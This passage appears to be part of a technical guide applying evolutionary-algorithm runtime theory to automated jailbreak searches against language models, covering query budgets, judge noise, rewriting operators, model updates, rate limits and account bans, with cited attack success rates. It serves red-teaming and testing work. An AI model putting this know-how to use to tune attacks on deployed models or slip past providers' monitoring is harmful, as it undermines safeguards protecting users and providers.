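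The researchers then repeated the search using a toxicity classifier to guide it. On Llama-3-8B, the search filled 388 cells, compared with 394 before, but the number of cells with a judge score above 0.5 fell from 370 to 288. They attribute this to the classifier, which detects overtly toxic text but often misses harmful content in a neutral or technical tone, so the search kept the wrong prompts. The comparison somewhat favours the judge-guided search, because the same judges measured the results.

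A middling score can also mislead. On GPT-5-Mini, the filled cells averaged 0.47 and no prompt scored above 0.50. Munshi and colleagues interpret this ceiling as a sign of strong alignment, but it may come largely from the scoring formula. The formula gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated probabilities, so the score apparently cannot exceed 0.5 unless a judge votes "unsafe". Even random prompts reached 0.50, so a tester should not read 0.5 as halfway to a failure.

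### How long a plateau takes to cross

The search can also reach a region where the score stops changing. In *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus*, Antipov and Doerr (2019) calculated how long the (1+1) EA spends in such a region. Their function $\text{Plateau}_k$ equals OneMax until only $k$ bits are wrong. All strings with between 1 and $k$ wrong bits share the second-best score, and only the optimum scores higher. Because the search accepts ties, it moves across the plateau without guidance from the score.

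Let $\alpha$ be the number of bits that a mutation flips. For any constant $k \ge 2$, the expected number of queries is

$$E[T] = \frac{n^k}{k!\,\Pr[1 \le \alpha \le k]}\,(1 + o(1)),$$

where the $o(1)$ term vanishes as $n$ grows. The factor $n^k/k!$ is approximately the number of strings on the plateau, and $1/\Pr[1 \le \alpha \le k]$ is the expected wait for a mutation that flips between 1 and $k$ bits. The theorem holds for every unbiased mutation operator that flips exactly one bit often enough.

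The result takes this form because mutation is symmetric. A mutation is as likely to turn a given string on the plateau into the optimum as to turn the optimum into that string. Once the search has wandered until it is equally likely to be at any of the plateau's $N$ strings, the next query therefore hits the optimum with probability $\Pr[1 \le \alpha \le k]/N$, and the expected wait is the inverse of this. The hard part of the proof is showing that the search behaves almost as if it were always at a random point of the plateau.

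For 50 bits and $k = 4$, the plateau has 251,175 strings, and a mutation flips between one and four bits about 63 percent of the time. The expected number of queries is therefore about 400,000, compared with 440 on OneMax and 15.8 million on Jump with the same gap. The theorem also shows that this number is almost geometrically distributed, so a 95 percent chance of success takes about three times the mean, or 1.2 million queries.

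The fitness-level method gives a much worse bound here. It uses the smallest chance of improvement from any string on the plateau, which is one in 15.8 million, for a string with four wrong bits. The bound is about 40 times too high because it leaves out moves that bring the string closer to the optimum without changing the score. An attack that rejects ties, as Square Attack does, cannot make these moves. A version of the (1+1) EA that rejected ties would usually reach the plateau with four wrong bits and then need about 15.8 million queries.

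On a plateau, changing the mutation rate can cut the expected number of queries by at most about 37 percent, because the rate matters there only through $\Pr[1 \le \alpha \le k]$, which is already 0.63 and cannot exceed 1. The rate matters much more on Jump with a gap of four, where raising it from 1/50 to 4/50 cuts the expected time from 15.8 million queries to about 1.1 million. A more informative score could save far more queries on a plateau than a new mutation rate, so a tester whose search is stuck on one should look for a better score before tuning the mutations.

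### How coarse a score can be

Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, study a function that shows how a coarse score slows the search. It divides the string into blocks of $\ell$ bits and counts the complete blocks before the first incomplete one. With $\ell = 1$ it is LeadingOnes, and with a single block it is Needle. In the earlier example of an agent with a multi-step malicious task, each step would require $\ell$ changes to the input, and the score would rise only once all $\ell$ were in place.

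They derive an exact formula for the (1+1) EA with mutation rate $p$ on a Needle of $\ell$ bits, starting from a random string:

$$E[T] = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \binom{\ell}{j}\frac{1}{1-(1-2p)^j}.$$

When the search already has $m$ complete blocks, a mutation must leave their $m\ell$ bits unchanged, so the time for the next block is this value divided by $(1-p)^{m\ell}$. Adding up the times for all the blocks, with 50 bits and $p = 1/50$, gives the following means.

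| Bits per block | Number of blocks | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (LeadingOnes) | 50 | 2,140 |
| 5 | 10 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 5 | 49,000 |
| 25 | 2 | 230 million |
| 50 (Needle) | 1 | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ |

Going from 50 blocks to ten only triples the query count. A score therefore does not have to rise with every edit, but the query count grows roughly in proportion to $2^\ell$ once the blocks are large. On a judge's scale with five or six grades, the number of changes the search must make between one grade and the next is the important quantity.

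LeadingOnes has enormous sets of strings with equal scores, but they cause no trouble because flipping one particular bit raises the score of any string short of the optimum. Doerr and Kelley point out that a plateau becomes difficult when the nearest improvement is several flips away.

A model that refuses in almost the same words every time could create such a plateau, and He and colleagues suggest that uniform refusals held back AutoDAN-Turbo on the gpt-oss models. Their results for individual targets give this some support. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 89.5 percent on the larger Llama model to 38.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b, and TAP's fell from 94.5 to 58.0 percent. The rate for BoN, which ignores the responses, fell only from 93.0 to 92.0 percent. If gpt-oss-20b were harder to attack in general, BoN's rate would probably have fallen further. But the attacks also send very different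 prompts, and gpt-oss-20b may simply be better at recognising those written by an attacker model. He and colleagues did not measure how often the feedback changed from one query to the next, which would have tested their suggestion more directly.

### Landscapes that researchers have measured

Most measurements of prompt landscapes come from attempts to improve prompts for ordinary tasks. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared three search methods on three such tasks, then checked whether similar prompts had similar accuracy. They turned each prompt into a vector with an embedding model and measured the cosine distance between every pair. For pairs at about distance $d$, the semivariogram is half the average squared difference in accuracy:

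$$\gamma(d) = \frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(a_i-a_j)^2,$$

where $P_d$ is the set of those pairs and $a_i$ is the accuracy of prompt $i$. On a smooth landscape $\gamma$ starts low and rises slowly. The researchers fitted a curve in which the correlation between accuracies falls as $e^{-d/a}$, and called $a$ the range.

| Task | Prompts | Range $a$ | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
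|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating apps as an agent | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Classifying financial entities | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the correlation in accuracy is still 0.37 at the range, which they describe as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated. It drops to 0.05 only at three times the range. Even so, two of the landscapes are much more rugged than the third. The sample also contains only prompts that entered the search's pool of the best two, so the curves describe the area around successful prompts and leave out most of the terrain a search must cross to reach them.

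*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) illustrates another sampling problem. Hintze scored two sets of prompts that ask a model to find errors in statements. The first contained all 1,024 combinations of ten instructions within a fixed template, and the correlation between scores decayed smoothly as the distance between prompts grew. The second contained 1,000 prompts chosen to be as different as possible, and the correlation peaked at intermediate distances. Hintze concludes that the shape of the landscape depends on how the prompts are generated. The sets also cover different distances, 0.002 to 0.385 in the first and 0.102 to 1.225 in the second. The second set therefore can't show how scores correlate across very small edits, which matter most to a search that changes one word at a time.

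*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stud ied searches in which a language model rewrites algorithms. It used a graph with algorithms as nodes and the search's moves as edges, for six design tasks and six language models. The landscapes had many peaks, so a search that accepts only improvements could get stuck on a low one.

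Munshi and colleagues measured attacks, which none of these three studies did, and their maps differ greatly between models. On Llama-3-8B, 94 percent of the filled cells scored above 0.5, so almost any search would find high scores. GPT-OSS-20B's map was rugged, with sharp drops between neighbouring cells, and 64 percent of its filled cells scored above 0.5. GPT-5-Mini's map was a nearly flat plateau just below 0.5. If these patterns reflect what a search would encounter, no single test function can describe all three models.

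The maps are weaker evidence about individual mutations. Each cell shows the best prompt the search found there, so typical prompts in the cell may score much lower. Neighbouring cells can also contain prompts about different kinds of harm, so a sharp drop between them may reflect the change of subject. And two features of wording cannot capture every difference between prompts. To apply a runtime bound, a tester would need to fix one harmful request and one mutation operator, then record how the score changes from parent to child.

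### Noise from sampled outputs and judge errors

When identical queries can produce different outputs or grades, the search can either reuse the parent's stored score or query the parent again before each comparison. Querying again seems safer, since one lucky score could otherwise block progress for a long time. Most theoretical work on noise assumes that the parent is queried again.

Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found the opposite for the (1+1) EA on LeadingOnes. Their noise flips bits of the input just before scoring, so the search sees the score of a slightly different string. If the search re-evaluates its parent at every step, its expected time is polynomial in $n$ only for noise rates of at most order $n^{-2}\log n$. For 50 bits, ignoring constants, that is about one disturbed score in 640. Without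 re-evaluation the search tolerates a constant noise rate. In the simplest case, mutation flips exactly one random bit and noise flips one with probability $q$. Apart from a small term that does not grow with $n$, the upper bound on the mean is then

$$n^2 \cdot \frac{1+q}{(1-q)^2}.$$

For 50 bits this is 2,500 steps without noise, about 3,400 if noise affects a tenth of the scores, and about 15,000 if it affects half.

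Without re-evaluation, the parent may keep a score that is too high, but a string whose true score is that high is usually only a flip or two away, and the search recovers when it finds one. With re-evaluation, a worse child can replace a good parent that gets an unlucky low score. Near the optimum, most mutations make the string worse, so the search can lose its progress repeatedly.

Experiments on 512-bit strings show the same contrast. When noise disturbed about one score in 512, the version with re-evaluation never finished within 26 million steps and on average got only 59 percent of the way. The version without re-evaluation behaved as if there were no noise. It was also tested on strings of 8 to 512 bits with noise disturbing about 63 percent of scores, more than the proof for that kind of noise allows. It finished within the time limit in all but one of those 896 runs.

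Using a population also protects the search against noise. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) studies a search that makes $\lambda$ children per step and re-evaluates its parent. If $\lambda$ is at least $C \ln n$ for a suitable constant $C$, a constant noise rate does not increase the order of the expected time on OneMax. Part of the reason is that about 36 percent of the children are exact copies of the parent. With 12 children and a tenth of the scores disturbed, the chance that no copy gets a correct score is below 1 percent, so a single bad score for the parent rarely makes the search lose progress.

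These results cover judge errors only if the errors resemble small changes to the input. A judge might instead give a hopeless output 4 out of 5, a grade that no nearby input can match. A search that never re-evaluates could keep the input that produced it for the rest of its budget. Noise added directly to the score can also be damaging. Antipov and colleagues cite a result that the (1+1) EA keeps its usual speed on OneMax if such noise is Gaussian with variance at most $1/(4\log n)$. For 50 bits, this means a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 50. With a variance of 1, the time becomes exponential. As a reasonable compromise, a tester can store the parent's score and query the parent again only if no child has matched it for a long time.

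Noise also distorts the final result, because a search tends to select inputs that scored well by luck. Zhu and colleagues improved a mental-health chatbot's prompt through eight rounds of tests on real users. The winning prompts' measured gains in next-day retention added up to 29.4 percent, but only 13.2 percent after correcting for this selection effect. In red teaming, the same effect can produce a false failure. If a judge wrongly reports a failure for 0.1 percent of harmless outputs, a search through 1,000 harmless outputs has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The tester should therefore have a second judge or a person review the output that ends a run.

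### Checks to run on a few hundred queries

The first check is how much the score varies when the same input is sent repeatedly, because this noise affects the other checks. A tester can pick 20 inputs with different scores, send each one five times, and calculate the variance among each input's repeats. Grading some outputs twice shows how much of that variance comes from the judge, without extra queries to the target.

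The number of repeats needed to confirm a real improvement grows as $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of repeated scores and $\Delta$ is the true difference. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) takes this scaling from the theory of bandit problems. With normally distributed noise and $\sigma = 0.8$ grades, four queries per input rank two inputs correctly about 95 percent of the time if they differ by one grade. If they differ by a quarter of a grade, the same accuracy takes 56 queries per input.

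The next two checks use a random walk, in which the tester mutates an input repeatedly and accepts every child, whatever its score. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026) applies both to a scheduling-like problem, the choice of fingerings for piano music. One is neutrality, the share of steps that change the score by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The tester should set $\varepsilon$ from the repeat-score variance, or else noise will make a plateau look as if it had slopes. The other is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how well one score predicts the next:

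$$\rho(1) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{W-1}(F_t-\bar F)(F_{t+1}-\bar F)}{\sum_{t=1}^{W}(F_t-\bar F)^2},$$

where $F_1, \dots, F_W$ are the scores along the walk and $\bar F$ is their mean. Values near 1 indicate a smooth landscape. Noise lowers the measured value, so if repeats account for half of the variance in the walk, a true autocorrelation of 0.96 will appear as 0.48.

Test functions with known runtimes show how far to trust these measurements. The table gives the values for a long random walk on 50 bits with the usual mutation rate.

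| Function | Steps that leave the score unchanged | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Expected queries of the (1+1) EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 46% | 0.96 | 440 |
| LeadingOnes | 96% | 0.94 | 2,140 |
| Plateau with $k=4$ | 46% | 0.96 | about 400,000 |
| Jump with a gap of 4 | 46% | 0.96 | 15.8 million |
| Needle | 100% | undefined | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ |

The checks easily detect a completely flat score like Needle's. But they cannot distinguish OneMax from Jump, because the two functions differ only within four bits of the optimum, and a random walk almost never gets that close. High autocorrelation therefore does not justify a query budget based on OneMax. The checks also make LeadingOnes look nearly flat, although it is easy to optimize, so high neutrality does not prove that a search will get stuck.

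A tester can get closer to the difficult region by starting more walks from the best inputs found so far. The tester can also check whether higher scores lead towards a failure. For each grade, the tester takes ten inputs, mutates each one 20 times and counts how many children are failures. If the failure rate rises clearly with the grade, the grade is a useful guide, at least over one mutation. If inputs with a grade of 3 produce failures no more often than inputs with a grade of 1, selecting for the higher grade is unlikely to help much. If no grade produces any failures, 200 mutations per grade are too few to tell, because a failure rate of 1 percent would still produce none about 13 percent of the time.

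## Checking the mutation operator and the target: do they stay the same?

A log of a few hundred queries describes the mutation operator and the target as they were when the queries were run. If either changes later, a budget based on the log can be far too small. The theorems still hold under more change than many readers expect.

### What drift theorems require

Drift theorems can apply even if the mutation operator changes during the search, and even if the search is not a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. The additive theorem requires only that the potential fall by at least $\delta$ on average at every time $t$ and from every positive value. The mutation rate may vary between queries, and an attacker model may read the whole log before it writes the next prompt. Lengler points out that some papers prove drift theorems for Markov chains and then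 apply them to searches whose potential is not a Markov chain. These papers reach correct results through technically incorrect proofs.

A bound on $E[T]$ only requires progress on average over the histories that lead to a given potential. Take the (1+1) EA on BinVal, with the number of wrong bits as the potential. If only the most valuable bit is wrong, the search accepts any mutation that repairs it, even one that spoils several others. The potential then falls by only $1/n^2$ per query on average, or 1/2,500 for 50 bits. But the search tends to fix valuable bits early, so it rarely reaches this string, and the average over all the ways of having one wrong bit is of order $1/n$. A log of real runs measures this kind of average. Most tail bounds require progress after every possible history, but the multiplicative bound used earlier does not.

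That bound also extends to rates of progress that change over time. If the potential falls by at least a fraction $\delta_t$ in step $t$, the same proof gives

$$\Pr(T > B) \le \frac{s_0}{a}\, e^{-(\delta_0 + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{B-1})}.$$

For OneMax with 50 bits and a constant rate, the risk of finding nothing after 940 queries is at most 5 percent. If the provider updates the model after 500 queries, and the update halves the rate without undoing any progress, that bound rises to 25 percent, and bringing it back to 5 percent takes 1,378 queries in total. If the update also doubles the remaining distance, it adds $\ln 2$ to the sum the search must accumulate, which requires another 188 queries at the slower rate.

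Stationarity matters when the tester has to estimate $\delta_t$ from a pilot, because a pilot measures the rate only over its own steps, whereas a proof can establish a rate for every future step. Applying the measured rate to later steps assumes that the operator and the target will keep behaving as they did during the pilot.

### Rewriting is not like flipping bits

Independent bit flips easily satisfy this assumption because they treat all positions alike, rarely change many at once, and depend only on the current parent. A language model that rewrites prompts is more likely to produce some wordings than others, can replace the whole text in one step, and is often given earlier attempts with their scores.

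The history is the easiest of these differences to handle, because an analyst can define the state of the search as the whole log plus the current candidates, and the potential as a function of that state. The large jumps are harder to handle. In Lengler's example, a search that can jump straight to the optimum takes at most $n$ steps on average, but variable drift gives a bound of order $n \log n$, which is about 2.5 times too high for 50 bits and four times too high for 1,000.

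The excess comes from the proof's rescaled potential, which is about $\frac n2(1+\ln s)$ when $s$ bits are wrong. A jump has probability $1/n$ per step and removes all of this potential, so it contributes $\frac12(1+\ln s)$ to the drift. Ordinary flips contribute about $\frac12$. At $s = 30$ the true drift is about 2.7, but the theorem uses only a drift of 1. A cruder potential, equal to 1 until the search finds the optimum and 0 afterwards, gives a tighter bound here. Its drift is at least $1/n$, so additive drift gives the bound of $n$ steps.

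Large jumps can make a lower bound inapplicable, not just less accurate. The negative drift theorem requires the probability of a step of size $j$ or more to shrink exponentially in $j$. Standard bit mutation satisfies this, because it flips at least $j$ bits with probability at most $1/j!$, which never exceeds $2/2^j$. Under that limit, a step of size 25 may occur at most once in about 17 million queries. An attacker model that makes such a step once in 50 queries exceeds the limit. Other constants would allow more frequent large steps, but no fixed constants allow a $1/n$ chance of crossing a distance proportional to $n$ as $n$ grows, so the theorem does not cover a search that makes such jumps.

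Asking the model for small changes may not produce them. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) evolved trading programs with an 8-billion-parameter model and measured each mutation by how often parent and child gave different trading signals on the same data. A small edit could alter nearly every signal, and a large rewrite could alter none. With prompting alone, the requested mutation strength (low, medium or high) had a correlation of 0.018 with the measured change. Training the model on measured changes raised this to 0.310, and further training on pairs of better and worse examples raised it to 0.824. Larger models may follow such requests better without training, but a tester should measure step sizes before relying on them.

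### A theory of guided operators

Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, propose a model that fits rewriting better. A search can generate a candidate from scratch, mutate an earlier one, or recombine several. Each of these operators is a probability distribution that may depend on its inputs and may favour improvements. Each has a cost, and the search receives some feedback on every candidate. If an attack sends every candidate to the target, it makes one target query per operator call.

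In this model, a search can reach a candidate only through the operators, a restriction that the black-box model used for universal lower bounds does not have. A real attacker can work out a promising input and submit it directly, so this model's lower bounds are not safe to use as rate limits.

Their first theorem is about scores on a line. Generation draws a score from a standard normal distribution. Mutation turns a parent's score $x$ into $\mu x + \sigma_M Z$, where $Z$ is fresh standard normal noise, and recombination turns $x$ and $y$ into $\lambda_1 x + \lambda_2 y + \sigma_R Z$. The coefficients $\mu$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are nonnegative. The result depends on the average share of its parents' score that a child loses, divided by the size of the noise. This ratio is $(1-\mu)/\sigma_M$ for mutation and $(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/\sigma_R$ for recombining two equally good parents.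 Let $\alpha$ be the smaller of the two ratios, or 1 if both exceed 1.

With a budget of $B$ queries, the best achievable score is on average about $\sqrt{2 \ln B}/\alpha$ if $\alpha > 0$. It grows in proportion to $B$ if $\alpha = 0$, and exponentially in $B$ if $\alpha < 0$. The growth rate depends on whether the operator preserves a good parent's advantage. If children fall back towards the average, the search has to keep relying on lucky noise, and larger strokes of luck quickly become rarer.

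A red-teaming budget depends on how many queries it takes to reach a given score. We assume a failure requires a score of 6, meaning six standard deviations above the average fresh prompt. We set $\sigma_M = 1$ and leave out recombination.

| Operator | $\alpha$ | Growth of the best score | Mean queries to reach 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts only | 1 | $\sqrt{2\ln B}$ | about 1 billion |
| Mutation keeps half the parent's score ($\mu = 0.5$) | 0.5 | $2\sqrt{2\ln B}$ | between 740 and 3,500 |
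| Mutation keeps all of it ($\mu = 1$) | 0 | proportional to $B$ | about 18 |

The lower end of the range in the second row is a bound that holds because a parent scoring below 6 has at most a 1/741 chance of producing a child above 6. The upper end is a bound from fitness levels a quarter of a point wide, for a search that always mutates its best candidate. With $\mu = 1.5$, a score of 1 would pass 6 after five mutations even without helpful noise.

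A tester can estimate $\mu$ by measuring scores relative to fresh prompts, plotting children's scores against their parents', and fitting a line. Noise in the parents' scores will make the slope look too small. A straight line may also fit badly near the top of a judge's scale, where scores cannot keep growing. A slope measured among low-scoring prompts may not hold among high-scoring ones.

Another theorem by Brandenberger and colleagues concerns diversity. The search has to produce a hidden string of $n$ bits. Generation returns a random set of positions and reveals whether the hidden string has an odd or even number of ones there. Recombination combines two such facts into a third. The search can keep at most $w$ candidates at a time, and the best possible number of queries is of order

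$$w + 2^{\,n-w}.$$

Recombining stored facts adds no information, so the hidden string can be recovered only once a new fact supplies exactly what the pool lacks. With $w$ stored facts, the chance of this is at most $2^{w-n}$ per generation. For a hidden string of $n = 50$ bits and a success probability of two thirds, the proof gives a minimum of 50 queries with a pool of 50 facts, about 430 with a pool of 40 and about 437,000 with a pool of 30.

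This problem is extreme because a single fact reveals almost nothing about the string, and only a large collection identifies it. An attack whose best prompts are useful on their own does not necessarily face such a penalty. Storing a log also uses no queries. The limit is more likely to matter for what the attacker model is shown, since ContextualJailbreak, for example, shows it at most two earlier conversations at a time.

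Brandenberger and colleagues also construct a problem in which a search needs all three operators. Generation supplies two starting points, one of them rare. Recombination can reach the right horizontal position between them, but always at height zero, and only mutation can climb from there to the peak. A search that uses any of the three too little ends up well below the best achievable score. Nobody has shown that attacks on language models have this structure, but a tester who switches off one operator to save money could lose more than that operator's share of the successes.

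### How much a rewrite should preserve

*Position* (Meyerson and Qiu, 2025) gives a simple example that separates the size of a rewrite from the quality of the feedback. A solution has $k$ blocks, and its score is the number of correct ones. A language model rewrites the entire solution, and each block comes out correct with probability 1/2, whatever it was before. All $k$ blocks are correct with probability $2^{-k}$, so the search needs $2^k$ tries on average. Keeping the best solution so far does not help, because the next rewrite discards it.

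Rewriting all ten blocks at once takes 1,024 queries on average. If the model instead rewrites one block at a time and keeps each improvement, each wrong block takes two tries on average, so ten wrong blocks take 20 queries. A 95 percent chance of success requires 3,066 queries with full rewrites and 28 with single-block rewrites.

The comparison assumes that the searcher knows where the blocks begin and end, and that the score rises with each correct block. If the searcher picks a block at random each time, the mean number of queries rises from 20 to about 59. Suppose instead that the judge reports only whether all ten blocks are correct, and the search starts from a random solution, rewrites one random block per query and accepts every result. It then needs about 2,340 queries, more than twice as many as full rewrites. Successive solutions differ in at most one block, so the search keeps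 returning to combinations it has already tried.

Real rewriting models probably fall between these cases, since they often keep much of what they are given. Suppose the model rewrites the whole solution, fixing each wrong block with probability 1/2 and keeping each correct block with probability 0.9. From $i$ correct blocks, it improves without losing any of them with probability at least $0.9^i(1 - 0.5^{10-i})$, and adding up the expected waiting times gives at most 21 queries. This is nearly as good as working block by block, and it doesn't require knowing the block boundaries. A tester choosing between attacker models should therefore measure how often a rewrite loses a feature that had raised the score.

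### Operators that repeat themselves

A rewriting model may also stop producing new variants. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by removing selection. They asked a language model to mutate a small program that controlled an agent in a grid world, accepted every valid result, and repeated this 300 times. To separate structure from detail, they also reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the control flow but replaces specific actions and directions with placeholders.

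The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the mutation instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87 percent of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons over the 300 steps, and the median was about ten. A classical operator that replaces random parts of the program visited about 143, so the language of the programs allowed much more variety.

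Many chains settled into short cycles, sometimes alternating between the same two programs. The instruction's wording had a large effect that was hard to predict. Across 30 chains per instruction, one that asked for exploratory modifications produced 140 skeletons on average, and one that asked for a small mutation produced 1.7. Other instructions that looked alike gave very different results. Results also differed between models given the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one skeleton in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, though there was only one chain per model and instruction.

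These were programs in an artificial language, not attack prompts, and Gurkan and colleagues leave open how selection would change the result. It might push a model out of the patterns it tends to repeat, or get the search stuck sooner. The result still points to a danger for query budgets. Bit mutation always leaves some chance of improvement, but a rewriting model that only alternates between two harmless prompts has none, so the expected hitting time is infinite.

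A short pilot can easily miss this slowdown. Most chains found new programs during the first 50 to 100 steps and then slowed sharply, so a pilot of 50 mutations would have covered only the productive part. A tester can run a long chain of rewrites without sending any of them to the target, which uses only calls to the attacker model.

Mixing in prompts written from scratch restores a finite bound. If each query has a one in ten chance of being such a prompt, and each such prompt causes a failure with probability at least 1/500, the expected number of queries is at most 5,000, even if the mutations never find a failure. If the mutations do make progress, replacing a tenth of them raises a bound based on that progress by only about 11 percent.

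### Differences between operators

Many attacks choose among several operators, so their rate of progress depends on the mix. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell) compared twelve operators in an evolutionary search for prompts that elicit toxic text. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts, another answered them, and an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1 served as the fitness. The search ran ten times, for 50 generations each. A child prompt counted as elite if it scored at least 70 percent of the best score so far, so the elite count measures progress rather than failures.

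| Operator | Invalid children (%) | Elite, of all children (%) | Elite, of valid new children (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting after seeing the ten best prompts | 44.0 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| Replacing words with antonyms | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Masking a word and filling the gap | 28.0 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Pairing similar sentences from two parents | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Fusing two parents | 55.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

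Children were invalid mostly because the writing model refused or ignored its instructions. Shelar and Desell recommend small word changes as the best use of a limited budget and advise using the first operator in the table sparingly, but their results support the opposite choice for a tester who pays mainly for target queries. If the attack discards invalid and duplicate children before they reach the target, the first operator produces elite prompts more than twice as often per query as antonym replacement. They also call it a high-variance operator, but the standard deviation of its score changes was 0.11, compared with 0.12 or 0.13 for most of the others. Its average score drop of 0.18 looks unusually large partly because they measured it against the best of the ten prompts shown, not an ordinary parent.

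The statistical evidence that the operators differ is much stronger for validity than for success. After correction for 66 comparisons, 34 pairs of operators differed significantly in their invalid rates, but only one pair differed significantly in the share of elite children, and that difference was barely significant. For the average change in score, the reported test statistic of 18.92 corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.06 with twelve operators, not the 0.007 in the paper. This ranking is not enough evidence to justify dropping an operator.

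All twelve operators lowered the score on average, most by 0.06 to 0.08. This may mean that mutation loses part of a parent's advantage, as with $\mu < 1$ in the Gaussian model. But the search scored each prompt only once, with random outputs, and favoured high scorers as parents. Some parents' scores were high by chance, so even exact copies would have scored lower on average.

The reported rates are averages over entire runs, so we cannot tell from them whether an operator became less useful as the search went on. They also depend on how the search managed its population. Early versions of the search with a fixed population size quickly settled on a single topic and found no toxic responses. A pilot should therefore record successes separately for each operator and each stage. If the tester or an adaptive controller later changes the mix of operators, the new overall rate is the average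 of the operators' rates weighted by the new mix, provided those rates have not changed.

### When the target changes

Providers can update a model or its filters while a search is running. An update may leave the same edits useful but change how much each one matters. *The (1 + 1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* analyses an extreme case, in which every step uses a new weighted sum of the bits. All weights are positive, so the optimum never moves. One variant assigns the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the bits in a new random order at each step.

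In this variant, the (1+1) EA with mutation rate $\chi/n$ needs order $n \log n$ steps if $\chi$ is below about 1.59 and exponentially many if it is above. When the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold is about 2.77. If the weights stay fixed, any constant $\chi$ gives order $n \log n$.

The first threshold follows from a short calculation. The search accepts a child if the heaviest flipped bit is a repair. Near the optimum, a mutation that flips $k$ bits usually repairs at most one of them, and that one is the heaviest with probability $1/k$. If the search accepts, the number of wrong bits falls by 1 and rises by $k-1$. Averaged over the number of flips, the drift is proportional to

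$$2(1-e^{-\chi}) - \chi,$$

which is positive up to $\chi \approx 1.59$. Above this, the search accepts too much damage along with each valuable repair. Farther from the optimum repairs are more common, so the search still makes progress there, then stalls. At $\chi = 3$ it stalls with about 73 percent of the bits correct.

For 50 bits and the usual mutation rate of $1/n$, the same acceptance rule gives a multiplicative drift of at least $0.27/50$, so the search takes at most about 904 steps on average. Each step uses two queries to compare parent and child on the current function, which brings the bound to about 1,800 queries, compared with 668 for a fixed OneMax. The number of queries therefore stays manageable even under constant reweighting, if mutations are small.

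The warning about large rewrites also applies to attacks, since a large rewrite can fix one feature that currently matters and ruin several that will matter later. The theorem's thresholds do not apply, because they assume independent bit flips and a score that every correct bit improves. The theorem also does not cover an update that removes the failure or moves it elsewhere.

*A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) describes an older result by Droste that covers a moving optimum. He studied OneMax with an $n$-bit target string in which one random bit flips with probability $p$ at each step. The (1+1) EA finds the target in polynomial expected time exactly when $p$ is at most of order $(\log n)/n$. For 50 bits, ignoring constants, that allows about one change every 13 queries. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*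 (2018) reports that the time is superpolynomial for any substantially larger $p$.

Model updates are much rarer than one in 13 queries, but a single update can change far more than one bit. If it moves the failures to unrelated places, the search has to start again, and only the queries between two updates count towards success. The transfer experiment in *ToxSearch* gives a rough idea of how much might survive a large change. Shelar and Desell sent 437 elite prompts to six other models, and the mean toxicity was 30 to 54 percent lower than on the original model. Part of this drop may again come from lucky scores. Two versions of the same model may also resemble each other more than these models do, unless the provider has trained the new version against the attack.

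Old scores become unreliable after an update. Under random noise, the (1+1) EA did better on LeadingOnes when it kept its parent's stored score, but a score from a previous version of the model can block the search indefinitely if no input now scores as high. After a known update, the tester should query the stored candidates again. To detect unannounced updates, the tester can send the same 20 inputs every 500 queries, which adds 4 percent to the budget. If the target normally gives repeatable outputs, an update that changes the output for a fifth of all inputs has a 99 percent chance of changing at least one of the 20. If outputs are random, the tester has to compare average scores instead and will miss smaller changes.

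Whether the theory remains useful after a new filter is added depends on what the filter blocks. If it blocks 30 percent of candidates regardless of their quality, each improvement becomes 30 percent less likely and the fitness-level bound grows by a factor of $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. If it mainly blocks inputs close to a failure, the search may face a gap like the one in Jump, and rates measured before the filter was added are of little use for predicting the search time afterward.

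Rate limits don't change how many queries the attack needs, but they make the search take longer. At 1,000 queries a day, a budget of 20,000 takes 20 days, and the model is more likely to be updated during a longer run. Account bans can end the search altogether. Suppose each query finds a failure with probability 1/500, and each unsuccessful query leads to a ban with probability 1/1,000. Even with an unlimited budget, the attacker then succeeds before the first ban only about 67 percent of the time. A tester working with the provider's permission may face no bans, so the tester's success rate can overstate that of an outsider with one account.

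Bans can also distort the data. A monitoring system may react most strongly to prompts that nearly work, in which case the banned runs are the ones that were closest to a failure. Treating them as ordinary censored runs, meaning runs that stopped early, would then make the attack look weaker than it is. This problem doesn't arise if the provider bans accounts at random. A tester should record why each run ended, along with the model version and the date.

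## Predicting success at large budgets from a small pilot

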